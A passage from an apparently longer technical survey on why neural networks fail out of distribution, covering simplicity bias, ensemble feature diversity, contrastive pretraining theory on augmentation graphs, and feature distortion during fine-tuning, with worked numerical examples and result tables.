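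A network could learn either feature here, but if one is simpler, networks tend to learn that one every time, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In one of their artificial datasets, a single cut along the first coordinate separates the classes. Along every other coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Each coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the first, even when there were 249 banded ones. Scrambling all the banded coordinates did not change the predictions. When the researchers removed the first coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the bands and reached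 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity or data does not explain why the earlier networks ignored them.

Networks trained on images behaved similarly. Shah and colleagues paired pictures of the digit 0 with pictures of cars, and pictures of the digit 1 with pictures of trucks. Four standard architectures classified the pairs by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle pictures.

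The bias persisted in another dataset, where the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they probably memorized many of the examples that the simple feature mispredicted, as in the thought experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li.

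It is less clear how strong this bias is on ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

### How a second domain changes what is worth learning

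A small calculation shows how variety could counteract this. Suppose that a shortcut, such as the indoor setting, gives the right label in 95% of cases, and that a core cue, such as body shape, does so in 90%. The set-up is otherwise that of the earlier example with shape and setting, with equally common labels, so each cue's ideal weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

shortcut: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

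core cue: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

The shortcut has the larger weight, so the classifier again follows it when the cues disagree. We now add an equal number of examples from a domain where the shortcut is right only 45% of the time and the core cue is still right 90% of the time. The shortcut is right 70% of the time over the pooled data, and its ideal weight falls to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.

| Training data | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Accuracy in the first domain | Accuracy in the second domain |
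|---|---|---|---|---|
| First domain only | 2.94 | 2.20 | 95% | 45% |
| Both domains | 0.85 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% |

A smaller second domain would also work. The core cue outweighs the shortcut once the shortcut's overall accuracy falls below 90%, which happens when the second domain makes up just over 10% of the data. In this example, variety helps only if it lowers the shortcut's accuracy. Adding more examples from the first domain would leave both weights unchanged, and so would adding a domain with different lighting, animals and cameras if the shortcut were still right 95% of the time there.

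These weights assume that the network already represents both cues. To see why variety might make it learn the core cue, suppose it has learned only the shortcut. In the first domain, the lowest possible average loss is then 0.199, and adding the core cue would reduce it by 0.080, to 0.119. Over both domains, adding the core cue would reduce the loss by 0.316, from 0.611 to 0.295, which is about four times the reduction in the first domain alone.

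A larger improvement does not guarantee that training will find the feature. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks ignored complex features that would have removed their remaining errors. Without the simple feature, however, the networks learned the complex ones, so weakening a shortcut should at least make the alternatives easier to learn.

### Evidence from ensembles

If training leaves out useful features, several networks trained on the same data should together have features that one larger network lacks. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) tested this with ResNet-50 networks that were trained on ImageNet and differed only in their random seeds. Zhang and Bottou joined the networks' feature vectors end to end and trained a linear probe on new tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. iNaturalist contains photographs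 of animal and plant species, and CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes.

| Networks | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
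| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

The wide network and the ten separate ones have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet but differ by 11 points on iNaturalist. The size of the feature vector cannot explain the whole difference, because the two sets of four networks have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained. When the four were trained jointly, one of them contributed nearly all of the accuracy, and their individual ImageNet accuracies differed by as much as 73 points.

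Some features seem to appear during training and then disappear. Zhang and Bottou combined the features from five snapshots of a single training run with a large step size. On tasks with only a few examples per class, the combined features worked about as well as those from five separate runs and much better than those from the best single snapshot.

Weight decay, a common penalty that keeps parameters small, may speed up this loss. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on that dataset from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the accuracy of a probe on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy fell by only three percentage points.

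All these experiments vary the random seed or the training method while keeping the pretraining data fixed. They are good evidence that networks leave out useful features, but only indirect evidence that more varied data would restore them.

They also seem to conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose ensembles failed to use the complex features, just as single networks did. A likely explanation is that the random seed affects which feature a network learns when several are about equally easy, but that with any seed the network learns an easy feature instead of a much harder one.

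To get networks to use the harder feature, Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the pairs of digits and vehicles. After training each network, Yunis took the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices and prevented the next network from using them. The early networks relied entirely on the digit. After many rounds, swapping the cars and trucks raised the error rate above 60%, which shows that the networks had started to use the vehicles. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs also fell, because vehicles are harder to recognize than digits.

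Blocking the strongest directions hardly helped when Yunis trained ten small networks on ImageNet and then fitted a probe on CIFAR-100. It raised accuracy from 29.8% for an ordinary ensemble to 30.4%. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1%. Penalizing similarity between the networks' internal representations raised the ensemble's accuracy to 35.7%, so an ordinary ensemble still misses useful features.

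For language models, an ordinary ensemble again did better than a larger single model on text from a new source, but no method for increasing diversity clearly improved on the ensemble. Yunis suggests that the similarity penalty made the representations look different without changing the predictions much.

### An experiment that varies only diversity

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied the data directly in *Facts in Stats*. They trained small transformers on artificial sentences, each containing one of 100 facts and following one of ten templates. A fact is a pair of tokens, like a country and its capital. A template sets where the two tokens appear and generates the other 48 with a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it.

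The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1, a fact always appears in the same template, while at 0.9 it appears in nine of the ten. Each fact and each template is about equally common at every level, so only the combinations change. In the test, the model receives the first half of a sentence, which contains the first token of the pair, and completes the rest. The OOD sentences combine facts and templates that the model has never seen together.

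Every model eventually performed perfectly on familiar combinations. Results on new combinations depended on what varied between the templates:

| What varies between templates | Each fact in one or two templates | Each fact in nine templates |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the other tokens | Recall slightly delayed, but the other tokens eventually follow the wrong statistics | Recall succeeds, but more slowly |
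| Positions of the fact tokens | Recall fails badly | Recall succeeds with little delay |
| Both | Recall fails, and the other tokens eventually follow the wrong statistics | Recall succeeds, but more slowly |

Fixed positions probably protect recall because they always show the model where the fact is.

The best level of diversity also depends on how long the model is trained. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best recall. By 16,000 steps, the models trained on highly varied data had caught up, while those trained on the least varied data had made little further progress except when the positions were fixed. A developer who stopped training early could therefore wrongly conclude that high diversity is harmful.

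Lack of capacity did not cause the failures. Even a one-layer model could learn the general solution from varied data, and a ten-layer model still failed at recall when diversity was very low. The general solution handles every combination, so it also minimizes the loss on the familiar combinations in narrow data, but training on narrow data tends to find a different solution.

To locate the problem, Behnia and colleagues retrained only the last layer on top of frozen features. Doing this with varied data barely helped when the features had been learned from narrow data. With features learned from varied data, the model generalized perfectly even when the last layer was retrained on narrow data. Last-layer retraining does succeed on some biased image datasets, where the features needed for the shift are already present.

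However, models lost their good features when trained further on narrow data. When Behnia and colleagues allowed the whole model to change, its performance on new combinations fell, and a one-layer model that had started with perfect recall also got worse. One possible cause is weight decay, which their optimizer includes. The training loss no longer requires the general features, so even weak pressure towards smaller parameters could gradually remove them. The same may have happened in Zhang and Bottou's CIFAR experiments.

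When only the positions varied between templates, the model's internal representations grouped sentences by fact at every diversity level, but grouped them less strongly by template as diversity increased. The model had learned to represent a fact in much the same way wherever it appeared. Variety seems to have helped here by removing irrelevant detail from the features, so "richer" may not be the best word for them.

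### Features that do not help with the task

The richer-features account assumes that networks fail out of distribution because they have too few useful features. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that networks can also fail because they learn useless features. In their theoretical model, core features predict the label perfectly and background features are uncorrelated with it. A two-layer network still learns both, and its loss stays high when the background features change.

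The cause is the ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. During training, many of these neurons come to respond mainly to one class. Suppose that one responds to every cat and to 10% of dogs, that the classes are equally common, and that a background feature averages 0.5 in both. If the neuron's response does not otherwise depend on the background, the average gradient changes its weight on that feature in proportion to

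½ × 1 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.225

Cat images increase the neuron's weight on the background feature. Dog images decrease it only when they activate the neuron, and most do not. In a linear network, both classes always contribute, so their effects cancel and the network does not learn the background feature.

This makes the neuron vulnerable to a change of background. If the core features contribute 1 to its input for a cat and the background features contribute 1.2, the total is 2.2. Reversing the background changes the total to −0.2, so the neuron outputs 0 and the core features lose their effect too.

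Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same process in deep networks. When they added red borders to all CIFAR-10 images, regardless of class, a network's learned features became visibly redder. They also trained new networks to reproduce CLIP's representations of the training images. Linear probes on these copies had similar ID accuracy to probes on CLIP, but on the ImageNet-based tests the copies closed only about half of the average gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP. The copies did worse on iWildCam and on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles.

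The copies may lack CLIP's robustness because CLIP had already seen images similar to the test images (contamination), but their narrower training data could also explain the difference. The copies were trained to match CLIP only on their training images, so they may not match it on sketches. Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that contamination alone makes CLIP robust, citing a study in which CLIP remained robust after images similar to the test images were removed from its pretraining data. But even without those images, CLIP's data were far more varied than the images used to train the copies.

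The gradient calculation suggests that varied data could also improve robustness by keeping the neuron from learning a useless feature, without adding any useful ones. If half of the training images came from a domain where the background feature averages −0.5, both the feature's overall average and the average change in the neuron's weight would be 0.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different explanation for why pretraining helps. They conjecture that sufficiently diverse data make the network keep background features but represent them linearly, much as in a linearly factored representation. A change of background would then interfere less with the core features. They report preliminary evidence but no proof.

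## Connections between domains in contrastive pretraining

For contrastive pretraining, researchers have proved something close to the conjecture by Zhang and colleagues. This method uses unlabelled images. It alters each image at random, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions (called augmentations) of the same image and dissimilar features to altered versions of different images. Under certain conditions, the features represent the object and the style along separate directions, so a head trained on sketches also works on photographs.

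Before a model can match groups of similar unlabelled pictures to labels, it needs a further assumption about which kinds of pictures augmentation tends to turn into one another. These conditions also supply that assumption.

### The augmentation graph

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes contrastive pretraining with an augmentation graph, whose nodes are all possible augmented images. The weight of the edge between two nodes, w(x, x′), is the probability of getting exactly those two images by picking a random original and augmenting it twice. The weight between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog is practically zero. Two very different pictures of bulldogs may not share an edge, but a chain of intermediate bulldog pictures usually connects them.

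The graph contains every possible image, not just those in the training set. Two training images almost never share an augmented version, so a graph of the training set alone would have hardly any edges between different images.

HaoChen and colleagues train the network on what they call the spectral contrastive loss,

L(f) = −2 × E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

where f gives the features, x and x⁺ are augmentations of the same image, and x⁻ is an augmentation of an independently chosen one. The first term rewards similar features for x and x⁺, and the second pushes the features of random pairs towards being perpendicular. Let w(x) be the total weight of the edges at x. Writing the averages as sums over pairs of nodes and completing the square gives, apart from a constant,

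L(f) = Σ [ w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) − √(w(x)w(x′)) × f(x)·f(x′) ]²

So the network approximates a table of normalized edge weights with products of feature vectors. If the vectors have k dimensions, then by a classical theorem the best approximation keeps the table's k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every image, and those with large eigenvalues assign similar numbers to strongly connected images.

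HaoChen and colleagues prove that a linear probe on these features has an error of order ε/φ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the lowest error any classifier can achieve when predicting an image's class from an augmented version of it. To define φ, divide the graph into k/2 parts so that the largest fraction of any part's edge weight that leaves the part is as small as possible; φ is that fraction. With ε = 0.0001 and φ = 0.1, the error is of order 1%. If the graph has k/2 or more disconnected parts, φ is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing, so a graph with more separate clusters needs more features.

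This theorem covers a probe trained and tested on the same mixture of images. Analyzing a shift from sketches to photographs requires examining the weak connections between clusters, which the theorem treats as negligible.

### Clocks and butterflies

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, work through an example with just four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Pretraining uses all four without labels, and the head then learns from the two labelled sketches. The graph has four kinds of edge weight:

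- ρ connects an image to itself, so class and domain stay the same.
- α connects the same class across domains, such as a clock sketch and a clock photograph.
- β connects different classes in one domain, such as a clock sketch and a butterfly sketch.
- γ connects images that differ in both.

An augmentation can plausibly change either the class or the domain. Removing the colours makes a photograph look more like a sketch, and a crop that keeps 8% of the picture may show nothing that identifies the object. Suppose that an augmentation changes neither 65% of the time, only the domain 15% of the time, only the class 18% of the time and both 2% of the time. Two augmentations of the same original then give roughly ρ = 0.12, α = 0.05, β = 0.06 and γ = 0.02.

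The graph has four eigenvectors, whose signs are the same for any values of the weights:

| Direction | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Value | Value with α and γ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ − α + β − γ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.09 | 0.03 |
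| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ − α − β + γ | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A network with three features keeps the first three directions and drops the mixed one. Each coordinate has size 2√λ, where λ is the direction's eigenvalue. Leaving out the constant coordinate, the clock sketch is at (0.66, 0.60), the butterfly sketch at (0.66, −0.60), the clock photo at (−0.66, 0.60) and the butterfly photo at (−0.66, −0.60). The two sketches differ only in the second coordinate, so a maximum-margin head trained on them uses only that coordinate and classifies both photos correctly.

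The clock sketch is farther from the clock photo (1.33) than from the butterfly sketch (1.20), so the features keep the two domains separate. The features are linearly factored, with perpendicular directions for style and object, the structure that Uselis and colleagues found necessary for generalizing to new combinations.

If we swap α and γ, a clock sketch is more strongly connected to a butterfly photo than to a clock photo. The three largest eigenvalues then belong to the constant, domain and mixed directions, so the network drops the class direction. The head still classifies the sketches perfectly, but it mislabels every photo because, along the mixed direction, the clock photo is on the same side as the butterfly sketch. Tests on sketches would not reveal this problem.

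### More classes, more domains

For larger problems, Shen and colleagues use a random graph with r classes, two domains and n images for each combination. Each pair of images has an edge with probability ρ, α, β or γ, depending on what the two images share. The theorem requires ρ to be larger than both α and β, and γ to be smaller than both. In other words, augmentation should most often change neither the class nor the domain, and it should be less likely to change both than to change either one. With r + 1 features and a head trained by least squares with a penalty η on large weights, the error in the unlabelled domain is then at most of order

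poly(r) / (η⁴ × (min(α, β) − γ)² × n)

with probability 0.999, where poly(r) is a polynomial in the number of classes. The proof also requires η to be smaller than (α − γ)/(8rρ). If α is smaller than β, halving the gap between α and γ therefore halves the largest permitted η, and the same guarantee needs 64 times as many images.

The proof extends to m domains, where the eigenvalues of the class directions exceed those of the mixed directions by n × m × (α − γ). This gap is five times as large with ten domains as with two, so adding domains makes it easier for the network to keep the class directions, provided α is larger than γ for the added domains too. If α is smaller than γ, the mixed directions have the larger eigenvalues and the gap grows with m in the same way, so adding such domains makes the class directions harder to keep.

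Two domains with no direct link can also be connected through other domains. Shen and colleagues construct an example with two labelled images and six unlabelled ones. Two of the unlabelled images cannot be produced by augmenting a labelled one. Ordinary training leaves the predictions on those two undetermined, so it can misclassify a third of the unlabelled images. Contrastive pretraining classifies all six correctly if α is larger than β + γ, because the other four unlabelled images link those two to the labelled images.

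Real graphs are much less regular than this. In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) prove a result that requires neither this symmetry nor that β be larger than γ. It mainly requires every image in the new domain to be several times more strongly connected to its own class in the labelled domain than to any other class there (a factor of 8 is enough). The connection to its own class may be weak, but it must exceed a constant times the square of the largest share of edge weight that leaves any cluster.

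This version no longer compares the connection across domains with the connection across classes. Earlier theory of a related method required the connection across domains to be larger. Shen and colleagues observed that a head that separates dogs from cats in photographs also works on sketches, and that a head that separates photographs from sketches of dogs also works on cats. The earlier requirement cannot explain both transfers, because the classes in one task are the domains in the other. Requiring either connection to be larger would therefore rule out one of the transfers.

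The four-image example suggests why β matters less than α. With ρ = 0.17, α = 0.05, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.02, the eigenvalues for the domain, class and mixed directions are now 0.11, 0.19 and 0.13, so three features include both the class and mixed directions. A maximum-margin head uses both, and their contributions to the scores for photographs have opposite signs. The head still classifies photographs correctly because the class eigenvalue is larger than the mixed one, which is true whenever α exceeds γ. But the scores for photographs are only (0.19 − 0.13)/(0.19 + 0.13), or 19%, as large as those for sketches, so a little noise could reverse their signs.

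The proof in *Beyond Separability* uses a different head, which takes the average features of each labelled class and gives more weight to directions in which the features vary strongly. This head approximately predicts which labelled class a random walk on the graph, starting from a new image, is most likely to be in after t steps. With the original weights of the four-image example, a walk from the clock photo has a 20% probability of being at the clock sketch after one step and an 8% probability of being at the butterfly sketch. After five steps, the probabilities are 24.7% and 24.4%. In a larger graph, a few more steps reduce the error from keeping only k eigenvectors, but too many steps erase the difference between the classes.

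This head also worked better in practice. In Living-17, the task is to recognize types of animals, and the two domains contain different subtypes, such as different species of ape. An ordinary linear probe had 54.7% accuracy on the new subtypes. A head built from class averages had 67.4%, and one step of extra weighting raised this to 72.0%. On the labelled domain, the class averages were less accurate than the probe. An ordinary probe can therefore understate how well the features transfer.

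### Tests on real images

Shen and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with domain-adversarial training, a method inspired by the domain-adaptation bound. Domain-adversarial training learns features that predict the labels but prevent a second classifier from telling the domains apart. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the domain without labels. All methods use the same strong augmentations. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art, and its row gives the average over 12 pairs of domains. Entity-30 resembles Living-17 but has broader classes, such as buildings. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

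| Dataset | Trained from scratch on labelled domain | Domain-adversarial training | Contrastive pretraining | Contrastive pretraining with extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 51.7 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 | – |

The comparison somewhat favours the older methods, because Shen and colleagues chose those methods' settings by accuracy on the test domain. The results in the last column fit the prediction that additional domains help, but those domains also add images, so the column is not a fair comparison with the others.

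In experiments by Shen and colleagues, contrastive pretraining improved accuracy only when it included unlabelled images from the new domain. Pretraining only on the labelled domain's images gave 62.7% on Living-17 and 52.3% on Entity-30, practically the same as training from scratch. Pretraining only on the new domain's images gave 70.4% and 60.3%. The connections between domains explain how a model can use such images without their labels, but pretraining still has to include images from the new domain.

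The contrastive features separated the domains. On DomainNet, a linear classifier on these features confused two domains of the same class in 7.5% of cases and two classes of the same domain in 7.0%. With domain-adversarial features, it confused the domains in 13.6%. So transfer does not require domain-invariant features, contrary to the usual reading of the domain-adaptation bound.

Shen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for class and for domain, and found that the cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.02. They interpret this as a sign that the features separate class information from domain information. The low similarity is weak evidence on its own, because two random vectors in the 2,048-dimensional feature space of a typical ResNet-50 typically have a similarity about that small. The comparison across domains is more informative, because classifiers for the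 same class, trained separately in the two domains, had an average similarity of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, well above chance.

To estimate connectivity, they trained a classifier to distinguish augmented images from two groups and used its error rate as a rough measure of how much the groups overlap. On DomainNet, the average error was 27.4% for the same class in different domains (α), 32.9% for different classes in the same domain (β) and 25.1% when both differed (γ). On Living-17, the corresponding figures were 36.6%, 21.4% and 19.6%. Both datasets meet the theorem's condition, although α is only slightly larger than γ on DomainNet.

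They then fitted a formula to the 12 pairs of DomainNet domains:

gain in accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^14.9 × (β/γ)^2.7

where the gain is relative to the worst starting domain for the same test domain. The formula accounted for 78% of the variance for one contrastive method, and similar formulas accounted for 79% and 60% for two others. For the methods that do not use contrastive pretraining, the average was only 21%, so the ratios measure more than how similar the domains are in general. But 12 points with two fitted exponents are not much of a test, and an exponent of 14.9 makes the formula very sensitive. An error of 10% in α/γ changes the predicted gain by a factor of about four.

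The pruning experiment is more convincing because it changes the connections directly. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the domain of Living-17 images and then pretrained only on the images it classified most confidently. This removes the images that could pass for either domain, and those images should contribute most to α. Accuracy on the new domain was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Pretraining on the images the classifier was least confident about also gave higher accuracy than pretraining on the ones it was most confident about. The experiment used only the four classes whose domains were easiest to tell apart, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

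### Wildlife cameras and tumour slides

The theory should also identify the tasks on which contrastive pretraining fails. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) compares its effect on the iWildCam camera-trap photographs and the Camelyon17 tissue slides. Qu and Xie pretrained a model with a contrastive method, trained a linear probe, and then fine-tuned the full model. They measured OOD performance by macro F1 (F1 averaged over species) on iWildCam and by accuracy on Camelyon17.

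| | Wildlife cameras | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|
| OOD score from scratch | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| OOD score with contrastive pretraining | 31.2 | 91.4 |
| α (same class, different domain) | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| β (different class, same domain) | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| γ (both different) | 0.076 | 0.152 |
| α/γ | 1.53 | 1.05 |
| β/γ | 0.93 | 1.30 |

Pretraining raised the score by 26 points on the slide data and by less than one point on the wildlife data. The slide data meet the condition of Shen and colleagues, but the wildlife data violate it because γ is larger than β. Qu and Xie conclude that generic augmentations connect the domains in the wildlife data poorly.

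This explanation fits only part of the theory. The violation is tiny, 0.076 against 0.071, and β is the quantity that *Beyond Separability* removes from the requirements. The ratio α/γ, which that theorem does need and to which the DomainNet formula gives by far the most weight, is higher for the animals than for the slides. Inserting the numbers into the DomainNet formula gives a value about a hundred times larger for the wildlife data, so it would predict the reverse of what happened. (The exponents come from another dataset, so only the direction of this prediction means anything.)

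One possible reason is that the estimates are poor. Qu and Xie averaged each one over only 15 pairs of groups, although iWildCam has 182 classes and almost 300 cameras. An average can also hide the pairs of species that are misaligned. This result doesn't show that pretraining fails on wildlife images in general, since Miller and colleagues found gains on the same benchmark from labelled ImageNet pretraining.

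Qu and Xie create the missing connections during fine-tuning. For the animal photos, they cut out each animal and paste it onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. For the slides, they vary the colours of the stain. The resulting models improved on the previous best OOD scores for comparable networks by 0.9% on iWildCam and 1.1% on Camelyon17. These targeted augmentations require someone to know in advance how the domains differ. They also work without pretraining, but Qu and Xie construct an example in which pretraining or augmentation alone has a high OOD error and the two together have none. In that example, pretraining spreads the labels to images that the augmentations cannot reach.

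### When the graph has no connections

All these theorems describe the data and the augmentations but leave out almost everything about the network. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue that theories that ignore the network's inductive bias cannot explain why contrastive learning works. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions more readily than others that fit the training objective equally well.

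In their example, each input is a list of numbers that are +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. Augmentation multiplies each of the other numbers by a random factor between 0 and 1. This changes only numbers that don't affect the label, but it keeps their signs, which are enough to identify the original input. Two different inputs therefore can't produce the same augmentation, and the graph has a separate piece for each input. Swapping the features of whole pieces then leaves the loss unchanged, even if the pieces have different labels.

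| Features | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4.939 | 100% |
| Same features, assigned to the wrong inputs | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model has the worst loss of the three trained models but by far the best accuracy. It succeeds because it cannot represent most of the bad solutions. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when augmentations of different inputs don't overlap and the features have few dimensions compared with the number of inputs, some features minimize the loss but do hardly better than chance. Under these conditions, no guarantee based only on the augmentations and the loss can be useful.

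Standard augmentations may be close to this situation. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class a new augmentation came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This shows that augmentations of different training images hardly overlap, which is consistent with the theory of HaoChen and colleagues. Their graph includes all possible images, so two training images can be far apart but still connected by a chain of unseen images. The test does not measure overlap in this full graph.

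Saunshi and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second experiment by adding a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, so that augmentations of different images could not overlap. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their features were almost useless for classification. The ResNet did not use the pixels and classified about as well as before. All three architectures had behaved similarly with the full set of ordinary augmentations, but differently once the researchers removed random cropping. So the graph may be a good guide when the augmentations are strong, but the architecture matters more as they become weaker.

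The connectivity estimates by Shen and colleagues and by Qu and Xie come from the mistakes of trained networks, so they measure which groups a network has trouble telling apart. This depends on the network's architecture and training as well as on true overlap, which may be why the ratios predict accuracy on DomainNet even if few sketches and photographs share an exact augmentation. A different network could therefore give different values for the same data. For example, α was smaller than β on DomainNet when the classifier was trained from scratch, but larger when it started from CLIP.

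Later theory takes the network into account. Saunshi and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models that covers their own example, using eigenvalues that depend on what the model can represent. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and leaves out many others. Their result also removes the original theorem's unrealistic requirement of more features than the graph has clusters.

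In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in terms of the hidden factors that generate an image, such as an object's shape, position and colour. They examine when contrastive training recovers these factors with all distances intact. This requires that the second image of a pair can have any combination of factors, whatever the first image is. If this holds, and the probability of two points forming a pair falls with distance in a specific way, the features with the lowest loss equal the true factors up to a rotation or reflection. If augmentation always leaves some factors unchanged, features that distort the distances can have a lower loss than the correct ones, however much data there is.

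Ordinary augmentations often violate this condition because cropping and recolouring change only some of the factors. Zaliaduonis and colleagues propose a corrected loss under which the undistorted features are among the best solutions, but other solutions do equally well. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the architecture mattered more when the pairs were less varied, which agrees with the results of Saunshi and colleagues. Transfer can fail even when augmentation reaches every combination. In the four-image example with α and γ swapped, augmentation still connects every image to every other, but the head mislabels every photograph.

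### Captions as connections

*Beyond Separability* defines its graph for any rule that produces related pairs, not just augmentation, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues list different recordings of the same scene as one possibility. A similar argument plausibly applies to CLIP's pairs of images and captions. A photograph and a sketch that share no augmentation may both have captions that mention a clock, which connects them through the text and raises α. A caption such as "a pencil sketch" connects clocks to butterflies within the sketch domain, which raises β.

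On this reading, captions connect the domains usefully when they name the object rather than only the style. This could also explain why removing the style names did not help with Quickdraw in the experiment by Kempf and colleagues. Transfer depends both on how close the styles are and on whether each drawing is closer to its own class than to the others.

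## How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

A pretrained network may give photographed and sketched cats similar features and still fail on sketches after fine-tuning on photographs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data but barely changes the features of other inputs, so a head that fits the changed features no longer suits the rest. In their theory, they assume the pretrained features are good, for instance because the pretraining data covered both distributions, and analyze how full fine-tuning affects them.

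### Why the features change unevenly

The theory uses a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into k features, and a head v turns those features into the prediction v·Bx. The loss is the squared error. For a training example with label y, a gradient step with step size η adds to B the matrix

2η × (y − v·Bx) × v xᵀ

This matrix affects only inputs that have a component along x. If an input u is perpendicular to every training input, no step changes its features Bu. The features of the training inputs keep changing until the model fits the labels, and gradient descent fits the head to these changing features at the same time. The model then applies the same head to the old features of u.

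A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let the correct label be x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has found the one feature the label depends on, b = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The only training input is (1, 0), with label 1. The head v is a single number that starts at 0.

Linear probing keeps b fixed and raises v to 1.41, so that v × 0.71 = 1. The model's weights, v times b, are then (1, 1), which is correct even along the second dimension, where the training data never vary.

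Full fine-tuning also changes b₁, the first feature weight. With very small steps, v changes in proportion to b₁ times the error, and b₁ in proportion to v times the error. Their squares therefore change at the same rate, and the difference between them stays at its initial value:

v² − b₁² = 0 − ½ = −½

Training ends when v × b₁ = 1. Substituting b₁² = v² + ½ gives v⁴ + ½v² = 1, so v = 0.88 and b₁ = 1.13. The second feature weight is still 0.71, so the model's weights are (1, 0.62). It predicts 0.62 at (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1. Training strengthened the feature along the training direction, so a smaller head was enough to fit the training example, but that head is too small for the other direction.

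Stopping training earlier would not help, because the second weight rises steadily from 0 to 0.62 and is closest to its true value at the end. The model would predict correctly at (0, 1) only if the head reached 1.41, but b₁ would then be 1.58 and the model would predict 2.24 for the training input.

The outcome depends on where the head starts:

| Initial head | Final head | Final b₁ | Final weights of the model |
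|---|---|---|---|
| −1.41 | −1.41 | −0.71 | (1, −1) |
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.13 | (1, 0.62) |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.88 | (1, 0.80) |
| 1.41 (from linear probing) | 1.41 | 0.71 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.34 | (1, 2.08) |

All five models fit the training example perfectly. The fourth row illustrates the idea behind LP-FT, which runs linear probing first and then starts full fine-tuning from the resulting head. In this example, the probed head leaves no training error, so fine-tuning doesn't change the features.

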